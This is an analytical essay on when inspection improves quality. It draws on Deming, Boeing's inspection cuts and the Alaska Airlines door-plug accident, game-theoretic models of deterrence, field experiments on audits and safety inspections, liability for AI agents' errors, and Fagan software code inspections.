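Deming estimated that about 85% of trouble came from faults of the system, such as poor materials, bad light or hasty design, and 15% from causes specific to a worker or machine, so he did not think managers should hold workers responsible for every defect. He based these figures only on what he had seen in his own work, and he expected them to change as a plant removed causes of either kind.

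One of his examples was a small shoe manufacturer whose operators spent much of their time rethreading their sewing machines. The owner thought the operators were inexperienced and careless. But every operator had the same trouble on every machine, and a few tests showed that the owner had been buying cheap, poor thread. The operators could not have bought better thread even if they had known the cause.

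Deming also studied a trucking company that sent a driver a warning letter after every mistake, such as signing for ten cartons and collecting nine. In a year, 150 drivers made 617 mistakes, about four each. If all the drivers had been equally prone to mistakes, very rarely would any of them have made 12 or more by chance. Seven drivers did, and they accounted for 18% of the total. Drivers with 5 to 11 mistakes accounted for another 51%, which Deming attributed to the system. He suggested studying the 102 drivers with fewer than five mistakes to learn how they made so few.

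The 51% is rough because it depends on where he drew the lines between the groups. But the company found that even the seven worst drivers had unusually difficult routes or very high mileage. The letters blamed individual drivers for mistakes that came at least partly from how the company assigned the work.

Deming gave another example of what some managers call responsibility. A worker had to repair every defective item that inspectors found in his shift's output, and do it in his own time. Deming thought this was wrong, even though it sounds fair, because a worker whose process is stable cannot reduce his defects by trying harder.

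Workers can't usefully take responsibility for quality without some power to change the process. Deming's model was the Japanese quality circle, a group of four to eight workers who studied and revised production in their own part of the plant. He put the circles' membership at three million in 1975. He also cautiously suggested paying workers to throw out defective material they received from an earlier stage.

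His estimate weakens the claim that inspection does harm by making workers careless. If 85% of defects come from the system, a plant where 2% of items are defective would still have 1.7% defective if every worker and machine were faultless. The claim is more plausible for managers, because a manager who can rely on inspectors to remove bad items has less reason to pay for better thread or a new machine. The plants that Papadakis described, which never improved enough to stop inspecting everything, are consistent with this, although some may have had processes that were hard to improve.

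### A car plant and some software companies

The best-known test of these ideas took place at a General Motors car plant in Fremont, California. The company closed it in 1982 after years of poor quality and bad labour relations. In 1984 it reopened as New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a joint venture that Toyota managed. Workers checked their own work and could pull a cord to call for help, and the line stopped if nobody solved the problem in time.

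The management scholar Paul Adler reported in a 1993 *Harvard Business Review* article that about 85% of NUMMI's first production workers came from the old plant. Absenteeism fell from over 20% to between 3% and 4%. James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos put NUMMI at about 45 assembly defects per 100 cars in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990). That matched Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan and was roughly a third of the figure for a General Motors plant in Framingham, Massachusetts.

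NUMMI is good evidence for Deming's view of workers, since largely the same people did much better work under a different system. It is weak evidence about inspection in particular, because Toyota also changed the managers, the training, the car, the suppliers and the promise of job security. There was no second plant with all those changes and the old inspectors to compare it with.

Some software companies have dissolved their separate testing departments. Yahoo's managers told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2015 that engineers made fewer errors once they had no testers to catch them. This is weak evidence, because Yahoo was automating its tests at the same time and the managers were describing their own decision. Microsoft merged many testing jobs into its development teams from 2014. In 2018 it had to halt a Windows update that deleted some users' files, and critics blamed the change,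 but a single bad release is also weak evidence.

DORA, a research programme on software delivery that now belongs to Google, has surveyed many more organizations. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that teams that needed approval for releases from outside the team, such as from a manager or a change board, released less often and took longer to deliver changes and to restore service after a failure. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' did.

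The survey's findings suggest that outside approval slows teams down without making their software more reliable. But the survey relied on respondents' reports about their own organizations, and companies with riskier software may be more likely to require approval. If so, equal failure rates with and without required approval could mean that approval was working. Approvers also often judge a written request without testing the software, so the finding applies better to formal sign-off than to inspection. There is separate evidence on reviews in which programmers read each other's code.

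### Boeing's plan to let mechanics check their own work

In November 2018 Boeing told the machinists' union that many of its mechanics would inspect their own work, which inspectors had until then checked in person. *Boeing braces for battle* (Tully, 2024) reports that Boeing planned to move 900 of its 3,000 quality inspectors to other jobs over two years, such as finding out why some defects were common. *Boeing overhauls quality controls*, in The Bulletin, described the aim as doing every task without defects, so that nobody would need to inspect it afterwards.

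The executive in charge, Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, had spent his career at Ford and Toyota. He said that mechanics lost time waiting for inspectors, that inspections were "only 87% effective", and that having a second person check the work added no value when the process was consistently stable.

Neither of his claims about quality justifies removing the inspectors. If "87% effective" means that inspectors found 87% of defects, mechanics working without them would have to make 87% fewer defects before the same number of defects would go undetected. A process can also be stable and still have a high error rate. According to Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts*, Deming recognized that companies may have to inspect everything in extreme cases, such as where safety is at risk.

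The union said that Boeing had already been removing inspections since 2017, and that by 2019 the number for each 737 MAX had fallen from 14,300 to about 11,000. The union had jobs to protect, but it also raised a serious problem with Boeing's data. The Herald reported that the union's newspaper had accused managers of pressing inspectors to have defects fixed without recording them. Boeing could then justify fewer inspections by showing the regulator a fall in defects. An inspector quoted in The Herald said the figures improved "only because the defects aren't being identified".

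Those were allegations, but the difficulty exists even in an honest company. If inspectors count the defects, a company that inspects less will usually count fewer. In 1975 Deming joked about a firm that reduced its defects by getting rid of eight out of ten inspectors. He wrote that this works until customers start returning the defective items with claims attached.

In 2020 the union took ten cases to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aircraft makers. In each, Boeing had replaced inspections with mechanics' own sign-offs or random sampling. Tully reports that in May 2021 the FAA found violations in all ten, and evidence that Boeing had given inspection authority to production workers without the right training or certification. The plan seems to have ended around then. Boeing says it restored the inspections.

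The FAA found that Boeing broke the rules when it removed these checks, but its findings do not show how many more defects escaped as a result. Showing that would require counting defects by the same method before and after the change.

### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. Many people linked the accident to Boeing's cuts to inspection.

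The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the plug's history through the factory. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) gives this sequence for September 2023:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Boeing staff find five faulty rivets beside the plug. The supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, has to replace them. |
| 6 September | A mechanic and an inspector working for Spirit record the rivets as replaced. Boeing's quality staff find them "just painted over". |
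| 8–11 September | Spirit declares the damage acceptable, and Boeing rejects that too. |
| 18 September | Someone opens the plug to give access to the rivets, which means removing four bolts, but creates no removal record. |
| 19 September | Someone closes the plug without the bolts, on a shift with no door specialists. |
| 20 September | A Boeing inspector signs off the job that included the rivet repair. |

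A removal record would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and required an inspector to check them. Without that record, nobody inspected the closed plug. The inspector who signed on 20 September told investigators that she had checked whether the rivet steps had signatures, and that this did not involve looking at the airplane. Interior panels already covered the plug when she signed.

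The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that ineffective FAA oversight contributed. The instruction on when to create a removal record was more than 50 pages long, with more space given to exceptions than to rules. Boeing had revised it 11 times in ten years without solving the problem. The only worker experienced in opening these plugs was on leave, and the door specialists on duty had never opened one.

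So investigators established that an inspection that should have taken place didn't, because the record was missing. That the cuts of 2017–2019 caused the accident is an inference, and there is some evidence against it. Boeing said that by January 2024 it had 20% more inspectors than in 2019. The 737 factory was also making fewer airplanes a month than before 2018, although many of its workers were new. People on the line may still have learned from the cuts that inspection mattered less, but this sequence of events doesn't show whether they did.

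The accident is stronger evidence against relying on mechanics alone. Someone closed the plug without its bolts, and an inspector checking it that evening could have seen that they were missing. A photograph a Boeing employee took at the time shows the plug without them. The system was also faulty, as Deming would have expected, because the plant depended on a worker remembering to fill in a record that few people understood.

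Boeing responded with both inspection and prevention. It added inspections at nine critical points in production and designed extra catches for the plug. Workers will not be able to fit the interior panel unless the catches are engaged, which is the kind of mistake-proofing Shingo recommended. The bolts will also hang from cords when removed, so anyone can see they are out.

### What independence buys and what it costs

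Boeing's quality staff twice refused to accept Spirit's word about the rivets. Spirit's inspector had signed for a repair that nobody had made. Spirit later said the mechanic had confused two airplanes. Boeing's staff did not work for the company that had to do the repair, so they had less reason to overlook the fault. The main benefit of separate inspectors is this freedom from production pressure, which mechanics checking their own work against a deadline cannot have to the same degree.

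Separating inspection from production causes delays and disputes. Seventeen days passed between the first report about the rivets and the opening of the plug. Meanwhile the airplane moved down the line, and workers fitted insulation, panels and seats around the unfinished job. Separate inspectors also aren't completely independent if they share an employer with the people they check. If the union's account is right, Boeing managers had pressed inspectors to leave defects out of the records.

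An outside inspector is even freer, but usually knows less about the work. The FAA had five inspectors assigned to production at the 737 factory. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors carried out 53 product audits there, along with other checks, and recorded 68 possible violations. In recording these, they did not mention the instruction for removing parts, although the FAA had known about problems with it for years.

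## Inspection as a way to make producers careful

Inspection can improve what customers receive by removing bad items and by changing how producers work. A driller who may be held responsible for a bad plate has a reason to drill the hole in the right place. The all-or-none rule includes only the benefit of removing bad items, because it treats the error rate p as fixed. Separate inspection departments may make workers feel less responsible, but inspection can make them feel more responsible if they face consequences for bad work.

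### The care condition

Suppose a supplier can take care over each part at a cost of e. If it doesn't, the chance that the part is defective rises by d. The buyer inspects a randomly chosen share q of the parts and detects a defect with probability s. Each defect found costs the supplier F, which could be a fine, a refund or the loss of future orders.

Carelessness saves the supplier e. It also adds d to the chance of a defect, and the buyer finds that defect with probability q × s, so the expected penalty rises by q × s × d × F. The supplier takes care if this is at least e, which means that

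q ≥ e/(s × d × F)

If care costs $2 a part, carelessness raises the defect rate by 10 percentage points, inspectors find 80% of defects and the penalty is $100, then q must be at least 2/(0.8 × 0.1 × 100), or 25%. The buyer can make the supplier careful with every part by inspecting one in four, as long as the supplier can't tell which ones. The required share depends heavily on the penalty:

| Penalty per defect found | Share of parts to inspect |
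|---|---|
| $20 | No share is enough |
| $25 | 100% |
| $50 | 50% |
| $100 | 25% |
| $500 | 5% |
| $2,500 | 1% |

The idea of combining monitoring and punishment in this way goes back at least to the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, who wrote about corrupt officials in 1974. Governments often have to rely on rare inspections and large penalties, as in the bottom rows of the table. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces but can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). At that rate, the penalty in the example would have to be at least 1,250 times the cost of taking care.

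False rejections weaken the threat, because a careful supplier then pays penalties for good parts too. If a is the share of good parts that inspectors reject, s in the formula becomes s − a. See's inspectors found 85% of bad weapon parts but rejected 35% of good ones. With inspectors like these, the buyer would have to check 40% of the parts instead of 24%, and would regularly penalize careful suppliers.

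### The inspection game

The care condition assumes that the buyer will keep inspecting. But once the supplier is careful, the buyer may want to stop.

Suppose 2% of a careful supplier's parts are defective and 12% of a careless one's. Inspecting a part costs the buyer $2. An escaped defect costs the buyer $50, while a detected defect costs the buyer nothing because the supplier replaces the part. If inspectors find 80% of defects, inspection breaks even for the buyer at a defect rate of 2/(0.8 × 50), or 5%.

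If the supplier is careful, the error rate is below break-even and the buyer saves money by not inspecting. But if the buyer never inspects, the supplier gains nothing from the $2 a part it spends on care, so it stops taking care. The error rate then rises to 12%, and the buyer should inspect everything. A manager who follows the all-or-none rule and updates p after each order could repeat this cycle indefinitely.

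Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. In its only equilibrium, both sides randomise, and neither can gain by changing what it does. The buyer inspects 25% of the parts, so care and carelessness cost the supplier the same. The supplier is careless with 30% of the parts, so the average error rate is 2% + 0.3 × 10%, or 5%. At that rate, inspecting and not inspecting cost the buyer the same.

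The buyer does better if it can bind itself to an inspection rate in advance, for instance by writing the rate into the contract:

| Situation | Error rate | Buyer's cost per part |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection, careless supplier | 12% | $6.00 |
| Both sides randomise | 5% | $2.50 |
| Buyer always inspects everything, careful supplier | 2% | $2.20 |
| Buyer commits to inspecting a quarter, careful supplier | 2% | $1.30 |

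Inspecting a quarter of the parts is the cheapest policy in the table, even though it is a mistake by the all-or-none rule. At an error rate of 2%, each inspection costs $2 and prevents only $0.80 of losses, but the inspections are also what keep the error rate that low.

When both sides randomise, the average error rate equals the buyer's break-even rate, which doesn't depend on the penalty. Doubling the penalty to $200 would still leave 5% of parts defective, because the buyer would inspect half as many. Cheaper inspection does reduce defects. If it cost $1 a part, the break-even rate would be 2.5%, and the supplier would be careless with only 5% of the parts. This result assumes that both sides calculate correctly and that the buyer can't commit to an inspection rate in advance, so it is a poor guide to how an ordinary purchasing department behaves. But it does explain why a harsher penalty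 can reduce defects less than expected if managers respond by inspecting less.

### What a supply contract can do

In the example, the supplier loses F but the buyer doesn't receive it. In *The Delivery and Control of Quality in Supplier-Producer Contracts* (1995), Diane Reyniers and Charles Tapiero studied contracts in which money passes between supplier and buyer. They modelled how terms such as price rebates and after-sales warranty costs affect the quality a supplier chooses, how often the buyer inspects, and the quality of the final product.

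Suppose the only penalty is a $40 rebate that the supplier pays the buyer for each defect found. Finding a defect is then worth $90 to the buyer, so the buyer's break-even rate falls from 5% to 2.8%. When both sides randomise, the average error rate also falls to 2.8%. A $40 penalty deters the supplier less than a $100 one, so the buyer has to inspect 62.5% of the parts, which it is willing to do because it keeps the rebates.

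A warranty can replace the threat of inspection. If the supplier has to pay $20 for every defective part that reaches a customer, carelessness costs it 0.1 × $20, or $2 a part, which is as much as care costs, even if the buyer never inspects. But someone has to trace the failure to the supplier's part, which is easier with a cracked casting than with an intermittent electrical fault.

*Information, Contracting, and Quality Costs* (2000), by Stanley Baiman, Paul Fischer and Madhav Rajan, models both sides of such a contract. The supplier decides how much to spend on prevention and the buyer decides how much to spend on appraisal, and each may be tempted to spend too little. What they can achieve depends on which facts the contract can refer to.

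A penalty that makes the supplier careful can also lead the buyer to inspect too little or too much. If the supplier pays the full cost of every escaped defect, the buyer has no reason to look for defects, even when finding them early would be much cheaper. If the supplier pays only for defects that the buyer finds, the buyer may inspect too much to collect the money. In a model of this kind, one solution is to charge the supplier the same amount wherever the defect turns up. The buyer then keeps the whole saving from finding it early, and the supplier still has a reason to prevent it. The amount should equal the average cost of a defect, counting those found in the plant and those found by customers. This works only if a court can verify both kinds of failure and the supplier cannot blame the buyer for damaging the part.

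### Does the threat of inspection work?

Economists have tested the effect of inspection on producers in field experiments, mostly outside manufacturing. The cleanest test is Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), which studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road. The typical project received about $8,800 of public money, and villagers ran it without contractors. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly chose some subdistricts (groups of neighbouring villages) and told the villages there, before construction began, that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

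After the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from each one to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Olken's team surveyed local prices and wages to estimate what each road had cost, and compared that estimate with what the village claimed to have spent. The team also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost during construction when nobody steals any.

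In the villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in the villages expecting an audit. The difference of 8.5 percentage points just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and one of Olken's alternative calculations reduces it to 4.8 points. When he included smaller works such as drains and retaining walls, the difference was about nine points in every calculation and clearly significant. Olken's own summary of roughly eight points seems fair.

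The improvement must have come from the threat of an audit rather than from anything the auditors corrected. They made their final visits after the engineers had measured the roads, and the villages that had also received an earlier visit did no better than the rest. An accountant using the all-or-none rule would therefore have given the audits no credit for the improvement.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was still missing, because the audits usually did not prove theft. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but most often it was a missing receipt or a broken procedure. In terms of the care condition, q rose to 100% while s × F stayed small. Where the village head had to stand for re-election within two years, and so had more to lose from a bad report, Olken estimated that only about 6% was missing. This result is less certain because it comes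 from a subgroup, but it is what the care condition predicts.

An audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468 per village. Olken suggested that auditing a quarter or half of the projects might achieve most of the benefit for less money. He did not test this, but he cited a study of call-centre employees in which extra monitoring had diminishing returns. Producers differ in how much they gain from carelessness and how much they fear being caught, so average care probably rises more gradually with inspection than it would if they were all alike. Identical producers would all become careful at the same inspection rate.

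### Making the inspectors careful

Inspectors may be careless or dishonest too, and then the producer has little to fear from them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to choose and pay their own private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

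The researchers sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements. The auditors had reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

The experiment covered 473 factories. In a randomly chosen half, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy, paying the most accurate half 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

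In the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced such reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. This is strong evidence that inspectors respond to their own incentives. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the results don't show that checking a fifth of the auditors' readings would be enough by itself. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise that change.

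The factories also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in factories under the new system than in the control factories. Part of this difference came from a few control factories with extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. Duflo and colleagues point out that a factory can be expected to clean up only if a truthful report would cost it more than reducing its pollution would.

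### Random and targeted inspections

Extra inspections do little if the producers inspected have nothing to fear from them. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a separate experiment that doubled the rate at which an Indian regulator inspected factories, with the extra visits assigned at random. The factories improved their compliance only slightly. An earlier version of the paper (2014) estimated that a visit in the group with extra inspections cost a factory about half as much, on average, as a normal one, because it was less likely to catch an extreme polluter.

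When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the researchers' simulations, these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a model, but it fits the experiment. A buyer who knows which suppliers are tempted to cut corners should likewise inspect them more often. The buyer should still make some random checks, since a supplier that knows it won't be inspected has no reason to take care.

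American safety inspections also have effects, though the evidence is less clear on why. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that were not chosen. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs after an inspection, with no sign of harm to sales or employment. The researchers took the injury figures from insurance claims because inspectors often tell firms to keep better records, which can make a firm's own log show more injuries even if fewer occur.

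Inspectors chose the workplaces at random, but the researchers didn't know the full list they had chosen from, so they had to match each inspected workplace with a similar one. A review on the Department of Labor's evidence website therefore rated the study's causal evidence as "moderate".

The same researchers later studied a federal programme that chose workplaces by a true lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that, among 13,251 workplaces, those the lottery picked had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years, a result just short of statistical significance. An actual visit must have a larger effect, because inspectors never reached about 20% of the workplaces picked and visited 24% of the others within the next three years. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel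 (2023) estimated that a visit reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. They also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

These studies measure what happens after a visit. If an inspector gets a missing machine guard replaced, the workplace becomes safer even if nobody there fears another visit. Levine acknowledged that the Californian study didn't measure how the threat of inspection affects workplaces that inspectors never visit, and the care condition is about that effect.

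### Where the threat fails

Some producers can't pay the penalty. Suppose a small supplier with total assets of $10,000 delivers 10,000 parts under the contract with a $100 penalty, and taking care costs $20,000. The supplier can lose at most $10,000 by being careless, which is less than the cost of taking care, however many parts the buyer inspects and however large the penalty is.

A buyer can respond by paying more than the market price, so that the supplier has valuable future orders to lose. Becker and Stigler proposed a similar remedy for officials, combining high wages with supervision. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

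The threat also fails if care prevents few defects. If carelessness raises the defect rate by only one percentage point instead of ten, a $100 penalty doesn't justify $2 of care, even when every part is inspected. Deming attributed about 85% of defects to the system, and penalizing workers won't remove those. Workers who can't reduce their defects can still hide them or persuade the inspector to ignore them. Olken warned that villages might learn to bribe auditors who came back year after year, and suggested changing the auditors frequently.

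Producers may also shift their effort to whatever inspectors check. The Indonesian auditors examined accounts and construction but not who got the jobs. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay in audited villages than in other villages. The average for all households was 30%. Olken thinks hiring relatives was probably a substitute for stealing, though he accepts that project heads may have hired them because they trusted them to work well. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its cleaning equipment for the visit and switch it off afterwards.

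The most awkward objection is that some people are careful without any threat, and inspection may make them less so. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld reported a similar effect in a laboratory experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One participant decided how much to give another at his own expense, and the other could force him to give at least a small minimum. Many participants gave less when the minimum was imposed, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust.

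In the supplier example, suppose 60% of suppliers would take care even if nobody inspected their parts. The average error rate without inspection is then 6%. Now suppose the buyer starts to inspect 10% of the parts, and this leads every supplier to weigh the penalty against the cost of care. They will all be careless, because the expected penalty is only $0.80 a part, and the error rate will rise to 12%. Inspecting slightly more than 25% would reduce it to 2%. A little inspection is therefore worse than none if it makes suppliers stop taking care out of goodwill, although few suppliers are likely to react so completely.

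Inspection can also displace checking by other people. Besides testing audits, Olken invited hundreds of people in some villages to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and found little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, built on his experiment and reported that these invitations substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. Villagers may have left the work to the auditors, much as Deming feared that two inspectors would rely on each other. The finding comes from dividing the villages of a single experiment into smaller groups, so it needs confirmation elsewhere.

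### Who pays when the producer is software?

An AI agent has no money to lose and no future orders to win, so a penalty can't make it careful. Reviewers' findings can still improve its work if its developers use them to train a better model. Shingo called this informative inspection, and it involves no threat. The care condition applies only to people and firms, at least three of which affect the agent's error rate: the vendor that sells the agent, the operator whose business deploys it, and the employee who gives it a task.

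The vendor can probably reduce errors most cheaply, because it can spread the cost over all its customers. Suppose it could spend $1 million to prevent one defect per hundred tasks over 100 million tasks, or 1 million defects in total. If customers check a quarter of the tasks and find 80% of the defects in them, a refund of $5 for each defect found would make leaving the defects in as expensive as preventing them. But this works only if customers report what they find and the contract makes the vendor pay. Software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability, and then its main penalty is losing customers who notice the defects and can switch to another product.

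The operator chooses the agent, decides what it may do without permission and pays for automatic tests. If a defect harms the operator's own customers, the operator already bears much of the escape cost and needs no inspector to make it careful. But it may have little reason to care about harm to strangers unless the law makes it pay.

The employee is the easiest to hold responsible, because her name is on the task. She can write clearer instructions and read the result before passing it on, but she can't change the model. Suppose that reading a result properly takes 20 minutes of her time, worth $20, and lowers the chance of a defect by ten percentage points. If her manager rechecks a quarter of her tasks and finds 80% of the defects in them, the penalty for each defect found would have to be at least $1,000 to make reading worth her time. Few employers could impose such a penalty, and few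 employees would accept it. If the firm holds her responsible for the agent's work without giving her time to read it, she will probably approve much of it unread.

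## Software code inspections: a case where inspecting everything paid

In the 1970s some IBM programmers began to read every line of new code in small groups before anyone tested it. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) described the method and reported that it saved more time than it took. If he was right, full inspection can be worthwhile even when skilled people do it slowly and by hand.

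### How a Fagan inspection works

IBM inspected a program at two main points. The first was when the design was detailed enough that each statement would become three to ten instructions of code. The second was when the code first *compiled* without errors, meaning that a computer could translate it into a runnable form. Neither stage counted as finished until the programmers had corrected every known error.

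A team usually had four members: the designer, the coder who turned the design into a program, a tester, and a moderator who ran the inspection. The moderator had to be a competent programmer and preferably came from another project, so that he had no stake in the work. The team went through five steps:

| Step | What happens | Pace for code |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | The author explains the work to the team | Needed only for designs |
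| Preparation | Each member studies the material alone | 125 lines an hour |
| Meeting | One member paraphrases the code aloud while the team looks for errors | 150 lines an hour |
| Rework | The author corrects the errors | 16 hours per thousand lines |
| Follow-up | The moderator checks that the author has dealt with every error | |

To prepare, team members studied a list of the kinds of error that recent inspections had found most often and a checklist of clues to each kind. At the meeting they covered every piece of logic and followed every branch of the program at least once. They did not discuss how to fix the errors they found. Fagan limited meetings to two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. If the author had to rework more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

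At these rates, four people together spend about 59 hours preparing and meeting for every thousand lines of code. Fagan expected the team to get more from that much time than a list of corrections.

The moderator recorded each error's type, whether it was major or minor, and whether something was missing, wrong or superfluous. In one of Fagan's examples, 31% of the errors in a group of modules (separate parts of a program) were in the links between parts, compared with the usual 18%. Managers who noticed this in the first 5% of the modules might be able to correct the cause before programmers wrote the other 95%, which is what Shingo called informative inspection.

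Programmers also learned within days which mistakes they tended to make. Fagan insisted that managers never use the error records to judge a programmer's performance. He said he knew of no case in three years where managers had used the records against anyone. The rule makes sense because programmers who expect a worse appraisal for each recorded error have a reason to dispute the errors.

### What the companies reported

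Fagan studied part of a large operating system that three programmers had designed and 13 had coded. Their coding productivity was 23% higher than IBM had seen without inspections, even after he counted the time spent on inspections and corrections. People sometimes work harder because they know someone is studying them, so he later sampled normal production, when inspections had become routine, and found a gain of about 22%.

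In the study that made inspections famous, the design inspection saved a net 94 hours per thousand lines of code and the code inspection saved 51. A third inspection, which checked whether programmers had carried out their plan for testing each unit, took 20 more hours than it saved.

Fagan also reported that inspected code had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code that had gone through a *walk-through*, a less formal meeting led by the programmer who wrote the code. This compares two kinds of review, so it can't show how much better inspected code is than unreviewed code.

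His other main example was a program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote for the insurer Aetna. Inspectors found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit testing found another eight. Acceptance testing and the first six months of use found none, so the inspections had caught 82% of all known errors. The work took 46.5 programmer days, while the company's estimating software had predicted 62. The result is impressive, but it comes from one small program, and the time saving is measured against a forecast.

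Fagan warned that IBM's results might not be representative. He was also judging his own method, and he later ran a company, Michael Fagan Associates, according to the biographical note in Fagan (2002), *A History of Software Inspections*.

The largest early study, *Experience with Inspection in Ultralarge-Scale Developments* (Russell, 1991), also came from an insider. It covered the inspection of 2.5 million lines of code at Bell-Northern Research, a telecommunications laboratory where Russell worked. Inspectors found about one defect for every hour they spent. A customer-reported defect took an average of 4.5 working days to repair, so Russell concluded that each hour of inspection avoided 33 hours of maintenance.

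Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, pointed out that this calculation counts every defect the inspectors found as one that would otherwise have reached a customer. Testers would have caught some of them. If they had caught nine in ten, an hour of inspection would have avoided about 3.4 hours of maintenance, which is still a good return but a tenth of Russell's estimate.

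Porter and his co-authors found similar problems in other companies' figures. Engineers at Hewlett-Packard spent 90 hours on inspections that found 12 critical and 78 noncritical defects. They claimed a net saving of 618 hours, assuming that each critical defect would have taken 20 hours to find in system testing and each noncritical one six hours of maintenance. But unit and module testing in the same project took about six hours to find each defect. If the critical defects had taken six hours each, the net saving would fall to 450 hours. If the noncritical defects would also never have needed fixing, the inspections took 18 hours more than they saved.

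Many companies also assumed that each defect found by inspectors shortened testing by a fixed amount. In the reviewers' experience, testers ran the same tests whether or not anyone had inspected the code.

The companies usually left out delay. A typical release of the software for AT&T's 5ESS telephone switch needed about 1,500 inspections, and each required four or more people to find a time to meet. For one release, Porter and colleagues estimated that inspections lengthened development from 60 weeks to 70.

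A case at the computer maker Bull HN is more persuasive because the developers had first decided not to inspect their code. They were rewriting a program in another language, and testing took six hours per failure. When they started inspections, they found defects in less than an hour each. The two methods probably didn't find quite the same defects, but the difference in time is large enough to explain why the team changed its mind.

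These reports make it likely that inspection was worthwhile in many projects, though with much smaller benefits than the companies claimed. Nearly all the reports lack a fair comparison with similar code that nobody inspected. Bisant and Lyle made one on a small scale with programming students. None of the students used inspections in their first project. In the second, 13 checked each other's designs or code and 19 did not. Those who inspected worked significantly faster than before, but a class project is weak evidence about industrial software such as the code in a telephone switch.

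### Do inspections need meetings and large teams?

Lawrence Votta, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, asked in 1993 whether every inspection needs a meeting. Most of the AT&T developers he surveyed thought inspections worked because people find more errors together. But in a set of design inspections he studied, reviewers found about 95% of the defects on their own before they met.

His colleagues then ran an experiment on a live project at Lucent Technologies, which had taken over this part of AT&T. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) covers 88 inspections over 18 months, while developers wrote a compiler. For each piece of code, the researchers randomly chose one, two or four reviewers and either one or two sessions. When there were two sessions, they also chose whether the code's author had to fix the problems the first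 team found before the second team began.

Two reviewers found more defects than one, but adding two more reviewers didn't increase the number found. Splitting the same number of reviewers into two teams didn't help either. When two-person teams inspected one after the other with corrections in between, the wait before the meeting rose from about 10 working days to 20, although only four inspections were done this way.

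Four reviewers did no better than two, which is odd because the reviewers rarely found the same defects. Porter and colleagues noticed that larger teams dismissed more of the reported problems at the meeting, and some of those problems may have been real. The researchers also had no reliable count of the defects in the code, and only 13 inspections had four reviewers, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, Lucent would have had to put in much more work to get that benefit, since effort rose with the number of reviewers.

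All the code in the experiment was inspected, so the experiment shows how to inspect with less effort but not whether inspection saves time overall. Its figures do allow a rough estimate. The median inspection took 22 hours of people's time per thousand lines and found 12 defects that mattered, or about one every two hours. If a defect that reached a customer took 4.5 days to repair, as at Bell-Northern, inspection would save as much time as it took if about one in 18 of these defects would otherwise have reached a customer who reported it.

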